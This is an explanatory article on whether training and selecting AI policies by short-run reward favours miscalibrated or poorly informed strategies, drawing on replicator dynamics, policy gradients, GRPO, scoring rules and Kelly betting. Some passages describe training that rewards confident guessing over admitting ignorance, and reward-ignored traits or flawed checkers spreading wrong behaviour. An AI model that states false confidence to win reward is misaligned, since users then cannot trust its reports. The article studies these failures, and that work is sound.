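# Does selecting trained AI policies on short-run reward favour miscalibrated or poorly informed strategies?

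## What do "selection on short-run reward" and "miscalibrated" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a way to train AI systems by trial and reward. The system acts, a procedure scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers have used it for game players, robot controllers and language models. The score usually arrives soon after the behaviour. It measures how things turned out, but does not directly measure whether the system had an accurate picture of its situation or how sure it should have been.

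An overconfident or ignorant system can therefore score well. The question of whether training tends to keep or remove such systems resembles a long-running debate in biology and economics over whether competition leaves only the animals, firms or traders that judge their surroundings correctly. Much of the disagreement comes from terms with more than one meaning, so this section defines them first.

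### Policies, rewards and horizons

A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A chess program's policy takes in a board position and outputs a move. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a policy that maps prompts to outputs. In the standard training set-up it describes, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

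Realised reward is what a policy received in a given run, luck included. Expected reward is its average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 1, while a gambling policy earns 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The gambling policy has a lower expected reward, 0.8, but it earns more than the cautious policy in 40% of single runs, and its total over ten independent runs is higher about one time in six. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made the same point about firms. Under uncertainty, each action has a distribution of possible outcomes, and the distributions of rival actions overlap. A manager can choose the distribution he prefers, but he cannot know in advance which action will pay most.

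The horizon is the length of time over which reward counts when someone judges or updates a policy. Shortening it can leave fewer outcomes to average, so luck affects the result more, and it can also cut off consequences that arrive late. For example, a factory controller that skips maintenance scores well over a week but badly over a year. Running it through a thousand separate one-week trials would average out the luck but still miss the breakdowns, because they happen after the week ends.

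### Where selection happens

Selection here means any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some policies or actions at the expense of others because of their reward. It happens in at least three places, which differ in what competes with what.

Within a single policy, selection is among actions, and it modifies the policy rather than eliminating it. The network tries several actions, and the training algorithm then makes a gradient update, a small change to the network's numerical weights that raises the probability of the actions that earned more reward than usual.

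Selection between whole policies chooses among networks. A developer can save snapshots of a network during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best on a test, or run a population of variants and copy the successful ones. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a pure case in which many copies of an agent face the same decision and only those that took the rewarded action reproduce.

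After release, products compete for users. When users leave one assistant for another, their money goes with them. This is closest to the selection Alchian described, in which firms with positive realised profits survive and firms with losses disappear.

All of these processes select on realised reward. Developers can't observe expected reward and can only estimate it by averaging many runs. The accuracy of that estimate varies a lot between a training algorithm that processes millions of samples and a manager who compares four checkpoints on one test.

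### Calibration and information

A forecaster is calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If it rained on only 40% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, they are miscalibrated and overestimate the chance of rain.

Miscalibration is a narrower failing than it sounds. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. The table shows three forecasters from that example and a fourth, an alarmist, added here.

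| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | How often it rained on those days | Calibrated? | Tells wet days from dry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% on odd days, 0% on even days | 100% and 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Base-rate | 50% every day | 50% | Yes | No |
| Hesitant | 75% on odd days, 25% on even days | 100% and 0% | No | Yes |
| Alarmist | 90% every day | 50% | No | No |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Anyone who knows the long-run frequency of an event can do as well by repeating that number, which is why *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes calibration as a minimal requirement. The hesitant forecaster has the opposite fault, giving the wrong probabilities but perfectly separating the days when the event happens from the days when it doesn't.

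So miscalibration and lack of information are different defects, and miscalibration is easier to repair. Anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can correct the hesitant forecaster by replacing "75%" with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the forecast was 75%. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this running correction removes the error due to miscalibration and keeps the forecaster's sorting of days, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. Relabelling can't fix the base-rate forecaster, who needs to learn something about the weather. A policy with this second defect is a low-information strategy, meaning that it ignores, or never gathers, information that would change the best action. Always saying 50% would not count as one if rain fell at random on half of all days, because no available information would improve the forecast.

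Calibration also depends on how cases are grouped. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines forecasts as calibrated on any chosen set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. The hesitant forecaster passes this test over a whole month, since 75% and 25% add up to one rainy day in every two. The same forecaster fails under the more common definition, which groups days by forecast and checks each group separately.

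Calibration matters for reward because a miscalibrated gambler can accept losing bets. Suppose a bet costs 0.70 and pays 1 if some event occurs. A gambler who puts the chance at 90% and takes a hundred such bets expects to gain 20. If only 60 of the events occur, the gambler loses 10. Höltgen proves more generally that if forecasts are calibrated within each group of cases that carry the same payoff, the total a decision-maker expects equals the total they receive. If two policies both meet this condition, the one with the higher expected total therefore earns more. The condition is strong, and even when it holds, the accurately estimated total may be low.

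### Beliefs that a policy states and beliefs that it acts on

Few policies output probabilities. A game-playing network, for example, only outputs moves. People often work out what beliefs would make sense of a policy's actions, then describe the policy as if it held those beliefs. This inference is loose because different beliefs can explain the same behaviour. If a robot always carries an umbrella, it could be acting as if rain were likely or as if umbrellas weighed nothing.

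Reward depends on what a policy does, so selection affects beliefs only through behaviour, and miscalibration lowers reward only when it changes a decision. Suppose the four forecasters each earn 1 for a right decision about the umbrella and 0 for a wrong one, and carry it when they put the chance of rain above 50%. The exact forecaster is right every day, and so is the hesitant one, because its errors never move a forecast across 50%. The alarmist carries an umbrella every day and is right half the time. The base-rate forecaster always says 50%, so it has no reason to prefer either choice and is also right half the time. The hesitant forecaster, which is miscalibrated, therefore earns twice as much as the base-rate forecaster, which is calibrated. But if umbrellas were so inconvenient that carrying one made sense only above an 80% chance of rain, the hesitant forecaster would never carry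 one and would get wet every other day.

Alchian gave an extreme example. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers would start moving again, though none of them had changed course or learned anything.

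A language model's stated confidence is behaviour too, since "I am 95% sure" is part of the output. Whoever designs the reward decides whether that confidence affects it. Damani and colleagues point out that a score that checks only the final answer gives the same credit to a model that knows the answer and one that guesses it correctly. The stated confidence may still change as other things in the network change, but such a score doesn't reward the model for making it accurate.

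### Scoring the forecast itself

A designer who wants to select on stated beliefs has to score them, and some scoring rules reward dishonesty. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while one who says rain is certain has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so this rule rewards overconfidence.

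A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the distance, so that lower is better:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

With the same 70% chance of rain, the expected scores now run the other way.

- Saying 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- Saying 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.
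- Saying 1.0 gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. The other widely used proper rule is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its penalty for confident errors is far heavier, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

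Averaged over many forecasts, the Brier score also separates the two defects in the weather table. Foster and Hart set out the standard decomposition into a calibration score (how far the stated numbers lie from the observed frequencies) and a refinement score (how mixed the outcomes remain among days with the same forecast). The exact forecaster scores 0 on both. The base-rate forecaster's 0.25 comes entirely from refinement, and the hesitant forecaster's 0.0625 comes entirely from calibration. The alarmist's total of 0.41 is 0.16 for calibration plus 0.25 for refinement. The hesitant forecaster does much better than the base-rate one because a proper scoring rule rewards both knowledge and calibration, and knowledge matters more in this example.

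### Three meanings of "favours"

The claim that selection favours poor strategies could mean that they survive, and survival can be defined more or less strictly. In *The Market Organism*, a 2006 study of traders with different beliefs, Blume and Easley count a trader as a survivor unless the trader's consumption shrinks to zero in the long run. That includes "negligible" survivors, who keep returning to a sizeable share but spend a vanishing fraction of the time there. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) is stricter and requires the trader's share of wealth to stay above some fixed positive level in the long run. A habit of overconfident phrasing that training never touches survives in either sense, even though it has not outcompeted any alternative.

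A second claim is that poor strategies come to dominate, meaning that their share of the population, or the probability a single policy gives them, approaches 1. Dominance depends on which other strategies are present, so a badly informed policy can take over a population whose other members are worse. Alchian compared this to a race in which the fastest runner wins the prize even if all the runners loaf.

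The claim could instead be that a poor strategy maximises the objective itself. Under the right-or-wrong reward that Damani and colleagues describe, admitting ignorance earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, so the best policy always guesses. This result does not depend on rivals or luck, and neither longer training nor better averaging would change it.

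The optimum also depends on whether one measures a single copy's reward or the growth of its lineage. In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the environment rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and all copies in a generation are rewarded for the same behaviour. A copy that always does the task earns reward 80% of the time, which is the most a single copy can achieve. But a lineage made up entirely of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest if each copy does the task with 80% probability and obeys the rule otherwise, even though each copy then earns reward only 68% of the time.

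These claims need different evidence. Finding overconfident policies in a trained population shows only that such policies can survive training. An ignorant policy may win a single contest by luck. A proof about the optimum doesn't show that any real training run reaches it.

### Two expectations

In their review *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) conclude that market competition weeds out mistaken beliefs in some economies but not in others, depending on such things as which risks people can trade and how patient they are. Many people expect competition to weed out error because mistaken beliefs lead to bad decisions, and whoever keeps bearing the losses shrinks relative to everyone else. In earlier work, Blume and Easley trace the financial version of this reasoning to an old Chicago School argument that markets favour traders with more accurate information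 until prices reflect those traders' views.

The opposite expectation is that competition rewards whatever happened to be profitable. Alchian held that success requires neither good reasoning nor the right motive, and that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than to those who carefully gather facts. He did not conclude that the results would be random. In his example, the only travellers who kept moving were those on the road with petrol. Perhaps for that reason, economists of different schools have embraced his article. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article, evolutionary economists hail it as the revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit.

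## How does training by reward differ from natural selection?

Alchian's travellers each picked a road, and selection only stopped those who picked badly. Natural selection also copies the survivors, so a small advantage compounds over generations. Biologists and game theorists describe this process with the replicator equation. One form of reinforcement learning follows that equation exactly, but the more common form has an extra factor that makes rare actions slow to recover.

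The equation describes only the average direction of change. Training and evolution can also differ in what competes, how luck averages out, how successive payoffs combine, and what remains of the losing options.

### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several types. If type i has share xᵢ and payoff fᵢ, and f̄ is the average payoff across the population, then:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

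Types with above-average payoffs gain share and the others lose it. The xᵢ in front is there because only existing members can leave copies.

Suppose two types, A and B, each make up half of a population of 100. Each member of A leaves 0.6 copies on average, and each member of B leaves 0.5. After one round there are 30 of A and 25 of B. The population has shrunk, but A's share has risen from 50% to 30/55, or 54.5%. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 every round, so A makes up 86% of the population after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. The same arithmetic is Bayes' rule if the shares are prior probabilities and the payoffs are likelihoods. In continuous time, A's share initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.55) = 0.025.

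### One learner as a population of actions

The shares can also be the probabilities with which a single learner chooses its actions. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) shows that a learning model psychologists proposed in the 1950s converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, as the steps become very small and frequent.

They studied the Cross model, in which taking an action that pays u (between 0 and 1) moves its probability a fraction u of the way to 1. Suppose a learner chooses action A, which pays 0.6, or action B, which pays 0.5, with probability 0.5 each. If it tries A, A's probability rises to 0.8. If it tries B, A's probability falls to 0.25. The average is 0.525, a rise of 0.025, exactly as the replicator equation predicts.

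But no actual learner ends up at 0.525. With steps this large, a few early tries of B can make the learner rarely choose A, even though A gives more reward. The Cross model does not reliably learn an equilibrium action, even when every alternative gives less reward (Ianni, 2011). Smaller steps reduce the problem because each try then has less effect.

### The extra factor in the policy gradient

Modern training adjusts a network's weights instead of setting probabilities directly. In the simplest case there is one situation, and each action a has its own adjustable score zₐ, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

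pₐ = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z_b)

If a policy chooses action a with probability pₐ and the action's average reward is rₐ, the policy's expected reward is J = Σ pₐrₐ. A policy-gradient update changes each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in that logit would raise J.

1. Increasing zₐ raises pₐ at the rate pₐ(1 − pₐ) and lowers each other probability p_b at the rate pₐp_b.
2. J therefore changes at the rate pₐ(1 − pₐ)rₐ − Σ pₐp_b r_b, where the sum runs over the other actions.
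3. Taking out the common factor leaves pₐ(rₐ − J).

Each logit thus moves by the action's advantage over the average, rₐ − J, multiplied by the action's probability, pₐ. The replicator equation would move it by rₐ − J alone. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identifies the extra factor pₐ as the reason ordinary policy gradients adapt slowly.

The natural gradient removes this difference. An ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move, while a natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. Moving a rare action's logit barely changes the policy, so the natural gradient allows a larger move. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The ordinary gradient equals a matrix F (the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive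 the probabilities are to the logits) multiplied by the list of rewards. The natural gradient undoes the multiplication by F, so each logit rises by its action's reward. Subtracting the average reward J from every logit changes nothing, because softmax depends only on differences, and the result is the replicator equation.

The next table compares the two rules for a policy that nearly always takes a mediocre action and has an average reward of 0.492. The last two columns give the initial rate of change in each action's probability.

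| Action | Probability | Reward | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.0072 | +0.0013 |
| Poor | 0.09 | 0.4 | −0.0083 | −0.0013 |
| Best | 0.01 | 0.6 | +0.0011 | −0.00005 |

Under the ordinary gradient, the best action at first becomes less likely because, although its logit rises, the usual action's logit rises almost seven times as fast. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this effect a "softmax gravity well", in which training drifts towards a worse action and can take many steps to escape.

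Softmax policy gradient training eventually escapes a low-reward strategy if the gradients are exact. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that after t steps the shortfall in expected reward is at most 5/(t × c²), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. If c is 0.1, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after 10,000 steps. If c is 0.01, the same guarantee takes a million steps. Actual training may be faster, since this is an upper bound.

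With two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1, the better one rises from 1% to 50% in 46 units of time under the replicator equation and 541 under the ordinary gradient. The unit depends on the step size, so comparing different starting points is more informative. If the better action starts at 0.1%, reaching 50% takes 69 units under the replicator equation, 1.5 times as long, and about 5,060 under the ordinary gradient, more than nine times as long.

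This delay arises even when the gradient is exact. When a policy learns only from the actions it tries, the factor pₐ comes from how often it tries each one. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that a rare action's logit gets a large push when the policy tries that action. The policy rarely tries it, though. A designer could compensate by dividing each push by the action's probability, but then an action with a 1% chance would have its push multiplied by 100 whenever it came up. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the replicator-style update has higher variance for this reason.

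Hennes and colleagues separated the effect from sampling noise in a game of matching pennies. The learner wins by matching an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that, and it sees the reward every action would have earned. They compared an ordinary softmax gradient with Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its reward and is equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete time. They measured how far each fell short of always playing tails, the best fixed choice. Hedge's shortfall stayed nearly constant however long the game was. The ordinary gradient's shortfall grew with the length of the game, and grew in direct proportion to it when they added a third action that always lost. The gradient learner couldn't recover quickly because it had made tails too rare by the time tails became the better choice.

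The two rules also differ when two options earn the same reward. The replicator equation preserves the ratio between them, but Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient widens any initial lead, as long as some third option earns less. If a sound method and a lucky shortcut score equally well in training, the gradient can therefore make whichever was more common at the start much more common than the other.

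### Group-relative updates for language models

Developers now usually train language models with group-relative updates. The best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and often divides by the standard deviation. It then makes the above-average answers more likely. The subtraction looks like the fᵢ − f̄ in the replicator equation, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a form of natural selection.

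Their own equations show that training by reward and natural selection progress at different rates. If p is the probability of a correct answer, progress under the replicator equation is proportional to p(1 − p). Under the ordinary gradient, it is proportional to the square of p(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets this, reducing the exponent from 2 to 3/2 when the checker is perfect. In that case, progress is about 127 times slower at a 1% success rate than at 50%, compared with 25 times slower under the replicator equation and 638 times slower under the ordinary gradient.

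These are averages, and individual groups often carry no information. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the reward provides no gradient when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get every answer wrong in 92% of groups of eight, and a model with no chance of solving it never starts to learn.

Comparing answers within a group can also change the goal of training. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that subtracting the group average leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged when each answer's reward depends only on that answer. In that case, the subtraction only reduces noise. But some rewards depend on the other answers. For example, a designer who wants a model's answers to vary in the same proportions as human opinion might penalise answers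 that match others in the group. GRPO then trains the model to produce answers that beat the rest of their group, which the paper compares to selection in small populations, where an individual can gain by harming its neighbours.

For example, when a group has only two answers and they are the same, both incur the same penalty, and subtracting the average cancels it. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would collapse onto the majority answer, and it did. On a set of opinion-survey questions, GRPO raised the squared error between the model's answers and the human distribution from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

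### What competes

The distinction between selecting actions and selecting whole policies can blur in a language model, because one network may contain several distinct ways of behaving.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built such a network. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. After GRPO training on A-labelled questions only, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

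In another version, the two policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. The reward checked only the final answer, on questions that only the Chinese-reasoning policy answered. On the other set of questions, the share of Chinese reasoning rose from 40% to 95% and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%. Traits that the reward ignores can therefore spread if they belong to a policy that gets more reward. The models were artificial, and the policies within ordinary language models are unlikely to be so cleanly separated.

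Evolutionary algorithms make whole policies compete explicitly. In the simple version that Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999) describe in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, a policy with twice the average score leaves twice as many offspring as an average one, and the algorithm then mutates and recombines these offspring. No step identifies which decisions produced the score. Bad decisions disappear because the policies that contain them leave fewer offspring.

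This crude accounting can be an advantage. In one of the survey's examples, an agent starts in a red or a green state and may reach either of two blue states that look identical to it. Turning left gives a reward of 3 in one blue state and a loss in the other. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each observed state, averaged the two blue states together. It valued left at −0.5 and right at 1, and settled on a policy that earned 1.0. The best policy goes to blue only from red, always turns left there, and earns 1.875. Evolutionary search consistently brought 80% of its population to that policy, even though the agents still couldn't tell the blue states apart. A policy gradient that credits every action with the total reward of the run should share this advantage, which is mainly over methods that learn values one step at a time.

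### When luck averages out and how payoffs combine

A policy gradient averages out luck over many updates. Any one update may reinforce a bad answer that happened to score well, but later updates can reverse it. Rad and colleagues studied this with a checker that makes random mistakes. In their analysis, mistakes slow learning but do not change where it ends, provided the checker passes correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it passes wrong answers at a higher rate, training drives out the correct ones. When the team added artificial errors to the checker for a model learning to write Python, performance switched from improving to deteriorating at the predicted point. Their analysis assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. If one kind of wrong answer passed more often than correct answers did, it would have a higher expected reward, and averaging would not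 remove it.

Evolutionary algorithms usually average each policy's score over several trials before selecting. A developer who picks the best checkpoint also averages scores, over a test set, but chooses only once. No later updates correct that choice, so a developer with many checkpoints tends to pick one that got lucky on the test set.

Payoffs also accumulate differently. Suppose good and bad years are equally common and affect every member of a population at once, which is a common risk. A bold type leaves 3 copies per member in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one, while a steady type always leaves 1.2. Over one good and one bad year, the bold type shrinks to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its starting size, while the steady type grows to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times. If each member's luck were independent instead, the bold type would grow by an average factor of 1.6 a year and outgrow the steady type.

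Hedge would give the bold option more weight in both cases, because it adds rewards before exponentiating them, and 3 + 0.2 is more than 1.2 + 1.2. To make it behave like a population under common risk, a designer would have to use the logarithms of the payoffs as rewards. Payoffs multiply in such a population, which is why Brennan and colleagues' mixed lineage outgrew the copies that always did the task. Hedging has no such advantage when a network is trained on average reward.

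### What remains of the losing options

Moriarty and colleagues observe that evolved policies usually discard knowledge of bad actions. In their example of a small grid, going right from one square leads to a best total of 15 and going down leads to 8. Once every surviving policy goes right, the population has no record of the reward for going down. Q-learning keeps the estimate of 8 and can update it if conditions change. Evolution can also lose good knowledge. If a situation rarely arises, mutations to the part of a policy that handles it barely affect fitness, and the correct response can gradually disappear. Moriarty and colleagues also note that value estimates stored in a neural network can fade, since updates from common situations overwrite what it learned from rare ones.

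Policy-gradient training leaves a rejected action with a low probability but keeps no estimate of its value, and no record of whether it was tried often and found bad or tried twice with unlucky results. Older methods for training language models used a second network, called a critic, to predict reward. GRPO removes the critic mainly to save memory, since it is often as large as the model itself, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Without a critic, language-model training is closer to natural selection, which also keeps no estimate of the value of rejected variants.

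### Current methods compared

Two other methods combine features of evolution and gradient training. Population-based training trains several networks with ordinary gradients and periodically overwrites the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Because it compares the networks after short intervals, it can favour short-term gains over later performance. Evolution strategies, despite the name, are closer to gradient training. They score many randomly altered copies of one network, shift the original towards the copies that did well, and then discard all the copies.

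| Process | What competes | When luck averages out | How payoffs combine | What remains of losing options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Whole organisms | Across copies if risks are independent, otherwise over generations | Multiply | Only what survivors carry |
| Value learning | Actions in each situation | In stored estimates | Add | An estimated value |
| Group-relative updates | Answers from one network | Over many small updates | Add | A low probability |
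| Evolution strategies | Altered versions of one network | Across versions and updates | Add | Nothing separate |
| Population-based training | Whole networks | Over trials before each copying | Add within trials, compound through copying | Only what survivors carry |
| Best checkpoint | Saved networks | On one test | Add | Nothing, unless someone keeps the files |

The amount of averaging before an irreversible choice should affect the accuracy of beliefs most when good and bad policies have similar scores. Starting frequencies should matter more in gradient training, where a well-informed but rare behaviour may stay rare for a long time. Common risk should matter where whole policies multiply, and much less where a single network learns from average reward. Memory should matter whenever a policy has wrongly rejected an action, because without a stored estimate the policy can discover the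 mistake only by trying the action again.

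## When does repeated selection favour accurate beliefs?

Repeated selection favours accurate beliefs most strongly when a type's payoff equals the probability it assigned to what happened. A type that is confidently wrong then shrinks quickly, and the types' shares of the population change exactly as Bayes' rule would update their probabilities. Gamblers who reinvest everything face payoffs of this kind, as do traders in some economic models. Populations of copied AI agents can face similar payoffs, but only when a single outcome determines the payoffs of all copies at once.

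### Selection as Bayesian updating

To update the probabilities of rival hypotheses after an observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood (the probability of the observation under that hypothesis), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out that the replicator equation does the same calculation if each type's payoff equals its likelihood.

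Suppose a population contains equal numbers of three types of forecaster, which always put the chance of rain at 50%, 70% and 90% respectively. The true chance is 70% every day. Each day, every forecaster leaves copies in proportion to the probability it gave to that day's weather.

| Weather so far | Share of 50% type | Share of 70% type | Share of 90% type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
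| One rainy day | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| One rainy day, one dry day | 45% | 38% | 16% |
| Ten days, seven rainy | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| 100 days, 70 rainy | 0.03% | 99.97% | Almost 0 |

The overconfident type leads after one rainy day but loses most of its share on the first dry day. Almost all of the population ends up with the same correct belief, even though no forecaster changes its beliefs. Because payoffs multiply, a type's total growth is the product of the probabilities it gave to the actual weather. The logarithm of that product is, apart from its sign, the type's total logarithmic score. This kind of selection therefore favours the types with the best cumulative score under a proper scoring rule.

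When no type is correct, the winner is the one closest to the truth, as measured by the KL divergence. If p is the true distribution and q is a type's forecast, the divergence is:

D(p‖q) = Σ pₓ log(pₓ / qₓ)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. Without the 70% type in the example, the 50% type would have won. Both remaining types are off by 20 percentage points, but the divergence is 0.082 for the 50% type and 0.154 for the 90% type, because the logarithm gives more weight to confident errors.

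Shalizi proves a general version of this result for cases where every hypothesis is wrong and the observations depend on one another in complicated ways. Under his conditions, the weight moves to the hypotheses whose divergence from the truth accumulates most slowly. The conditions require that each hypothesis's average performance settle to a long-run value and that the initial population not put too much weight on very bad hypotheses. He remarks that it is hard to see how updating could succeed if past performance were no guide to future results.

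Selection on predictions can make a population's forecasts accurate while leaving all its members wrong about how the process works, as in Shalizi's own example. The data are a random string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. Every hypothesis predicts the next symbol from some fixed number of previous symbols and gives each symbol at least a small chance. The weight keeps moving to hypotheses that use more previous symbols, and the population's combined predictions converge to the correct probabilities. But every hypothesis still allows for a single 1 between two 0s, which can never happen.

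According to Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, the equivalence with Bayes' rule holds only for pure selection in infinite populations, and fails once copying introduces mutations. He splits the change in a population's average fitness into a contribution from selection, which is never negative, and one from mutation, which can be. In the previous section's example, members of type A left 0.6 copies on average and those of type B left 0.5. Suppose that 2% of A's copies turn into B, and none of B's turn into A. A's share then stops rising at 88%, where the two contributions cancel, so B never disappears.

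A more serious limit for trained policies is that their payoffs are rarely likelihoods. Under the umbrella reward described earlier, for example, the 70% and 90% types would both carry an umbrella every day and earn the same, so selection would never change the ratio between them. More generally, Iacovacci points out that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but many systems that follow that equation are not doing inference.

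### What a wrong belief costs in growth

In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a wrong belief slows the growth of a gambler's money. Before every race, the gambler divides all of their money among the horses, betting a share bₓ on horse x. The bookmaker takes no commission and pays 1/rₓ for each unit bet on the winner, so rₓ is the probability implied by the odds. If horse x wins, the gambler's money is multiplied by bₓ/rₓ. The growth rate is the average logarithm of this factor under the true probabilities pₓ.

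1. The growth rate is Σ pₓ log(bₓ / rₓ).
2. Each logarithm equals log(pₓ / rₓ) − log(pₓ / bₓ).
3. The growth rate is therefore D(p‖r) − D(p‖b).

The first term is the bookmaker's error and the second is the gambler's. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the gambler's money grows fastest when b equals p, meaning that the share of money bet on each horse matches its true chance of winning. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) notes that this optimal split does not depend on the payouts. Any other split reduces the growth rate by exactly D(p‖b).

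A gambler with inaccurate beliefs can still make money if the bookmaker's odds are less accurate. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has a true chance of 80%, and the odds imply 60%. A gambler who bets 80% of their money on the favourite and the rest on the other horse typically gains 9.6% per race. An overconfident gambler who puts 90% on the favourite still gains 4.8%, because the bookmaker is further from the truth. One who puts 99% on the favourite loses 29% per race. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in betting markets, uses the same formula, in which growth is positive when the agent's model is closer to the truth than the market's implied probabilities. If all of an agent's competitors are poorly informed, growth shows only that the agent is less wrong than they are.

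*Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) observes that even when gamblers know the true probabilities, most bet only a fraction of what Kelly's formula recommends, accepting slower growth in return for less risk. Someone who inferred beliefs from stakes alone could mistake this caution for a lower estimate of the chance of winning.

### Copies of an AI agent

Brennan and colleagues apply Kelly's mathematics to copies of an AI agent. In their earlier example, the environment rewards doing a task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the rest, and only rewarded copies reproduce. If a share f of the copies does the task, the lineage multiplies by an amount proportional to f in task generations and to 1 − f in conduct generations. Its growth rate is therefore:

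constant + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

The slope of this expression is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 0.8. The copies correspond to the gambler's money, and the lineage grows fastest when it divides them in the same proportions as the rewards. The table shows how other divisions compare.

| Share of copies doing the task | How often a copy earns reward | Growth rate lost | Typical shortfall per generation |
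|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.193 | 17.5% |
| 70% | 62% | 0.026 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 68% | 0 | None |
| 90% | 74% | 0.044 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.429 | 35% |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite | Dies out in the first conduct generation |

Small departures from 80% cost little, and doubling a small departure roughly quadruples the cost.

The advantage of matching depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced its own independent outcome, the lineage would grow each generation by an amount proportional to the second column of the table, and a lineage that always did the task would grow fastest. Brennan and colleagues also work out intermediate cases. When the outcome is common to all copies in half of the generations and independent in the rest, the best share is 0.88. When it is common in only a tenth of them, the best share is 0.97, and a lineage that divides its copies 80 to 20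 falls behind by about 10% per generation.

In deployment, copies of an assistant face common risk when one platform rule applies to all of them, and independent risk when separate customers each judge their own copy. Two such environments could favour different behaviour even if they reward the task equally often overall.

The result also depends on how many copies the losers leave. If a copy that does the task in a conduct generation leaves 10% as many copies as one that obeys the rule, the best share of copies doing the task rises from 0.80 to 0.89. If it leaves 20% as many, always doing the task becomes optimal, even though the environment still rewards conduct in one generation in five.

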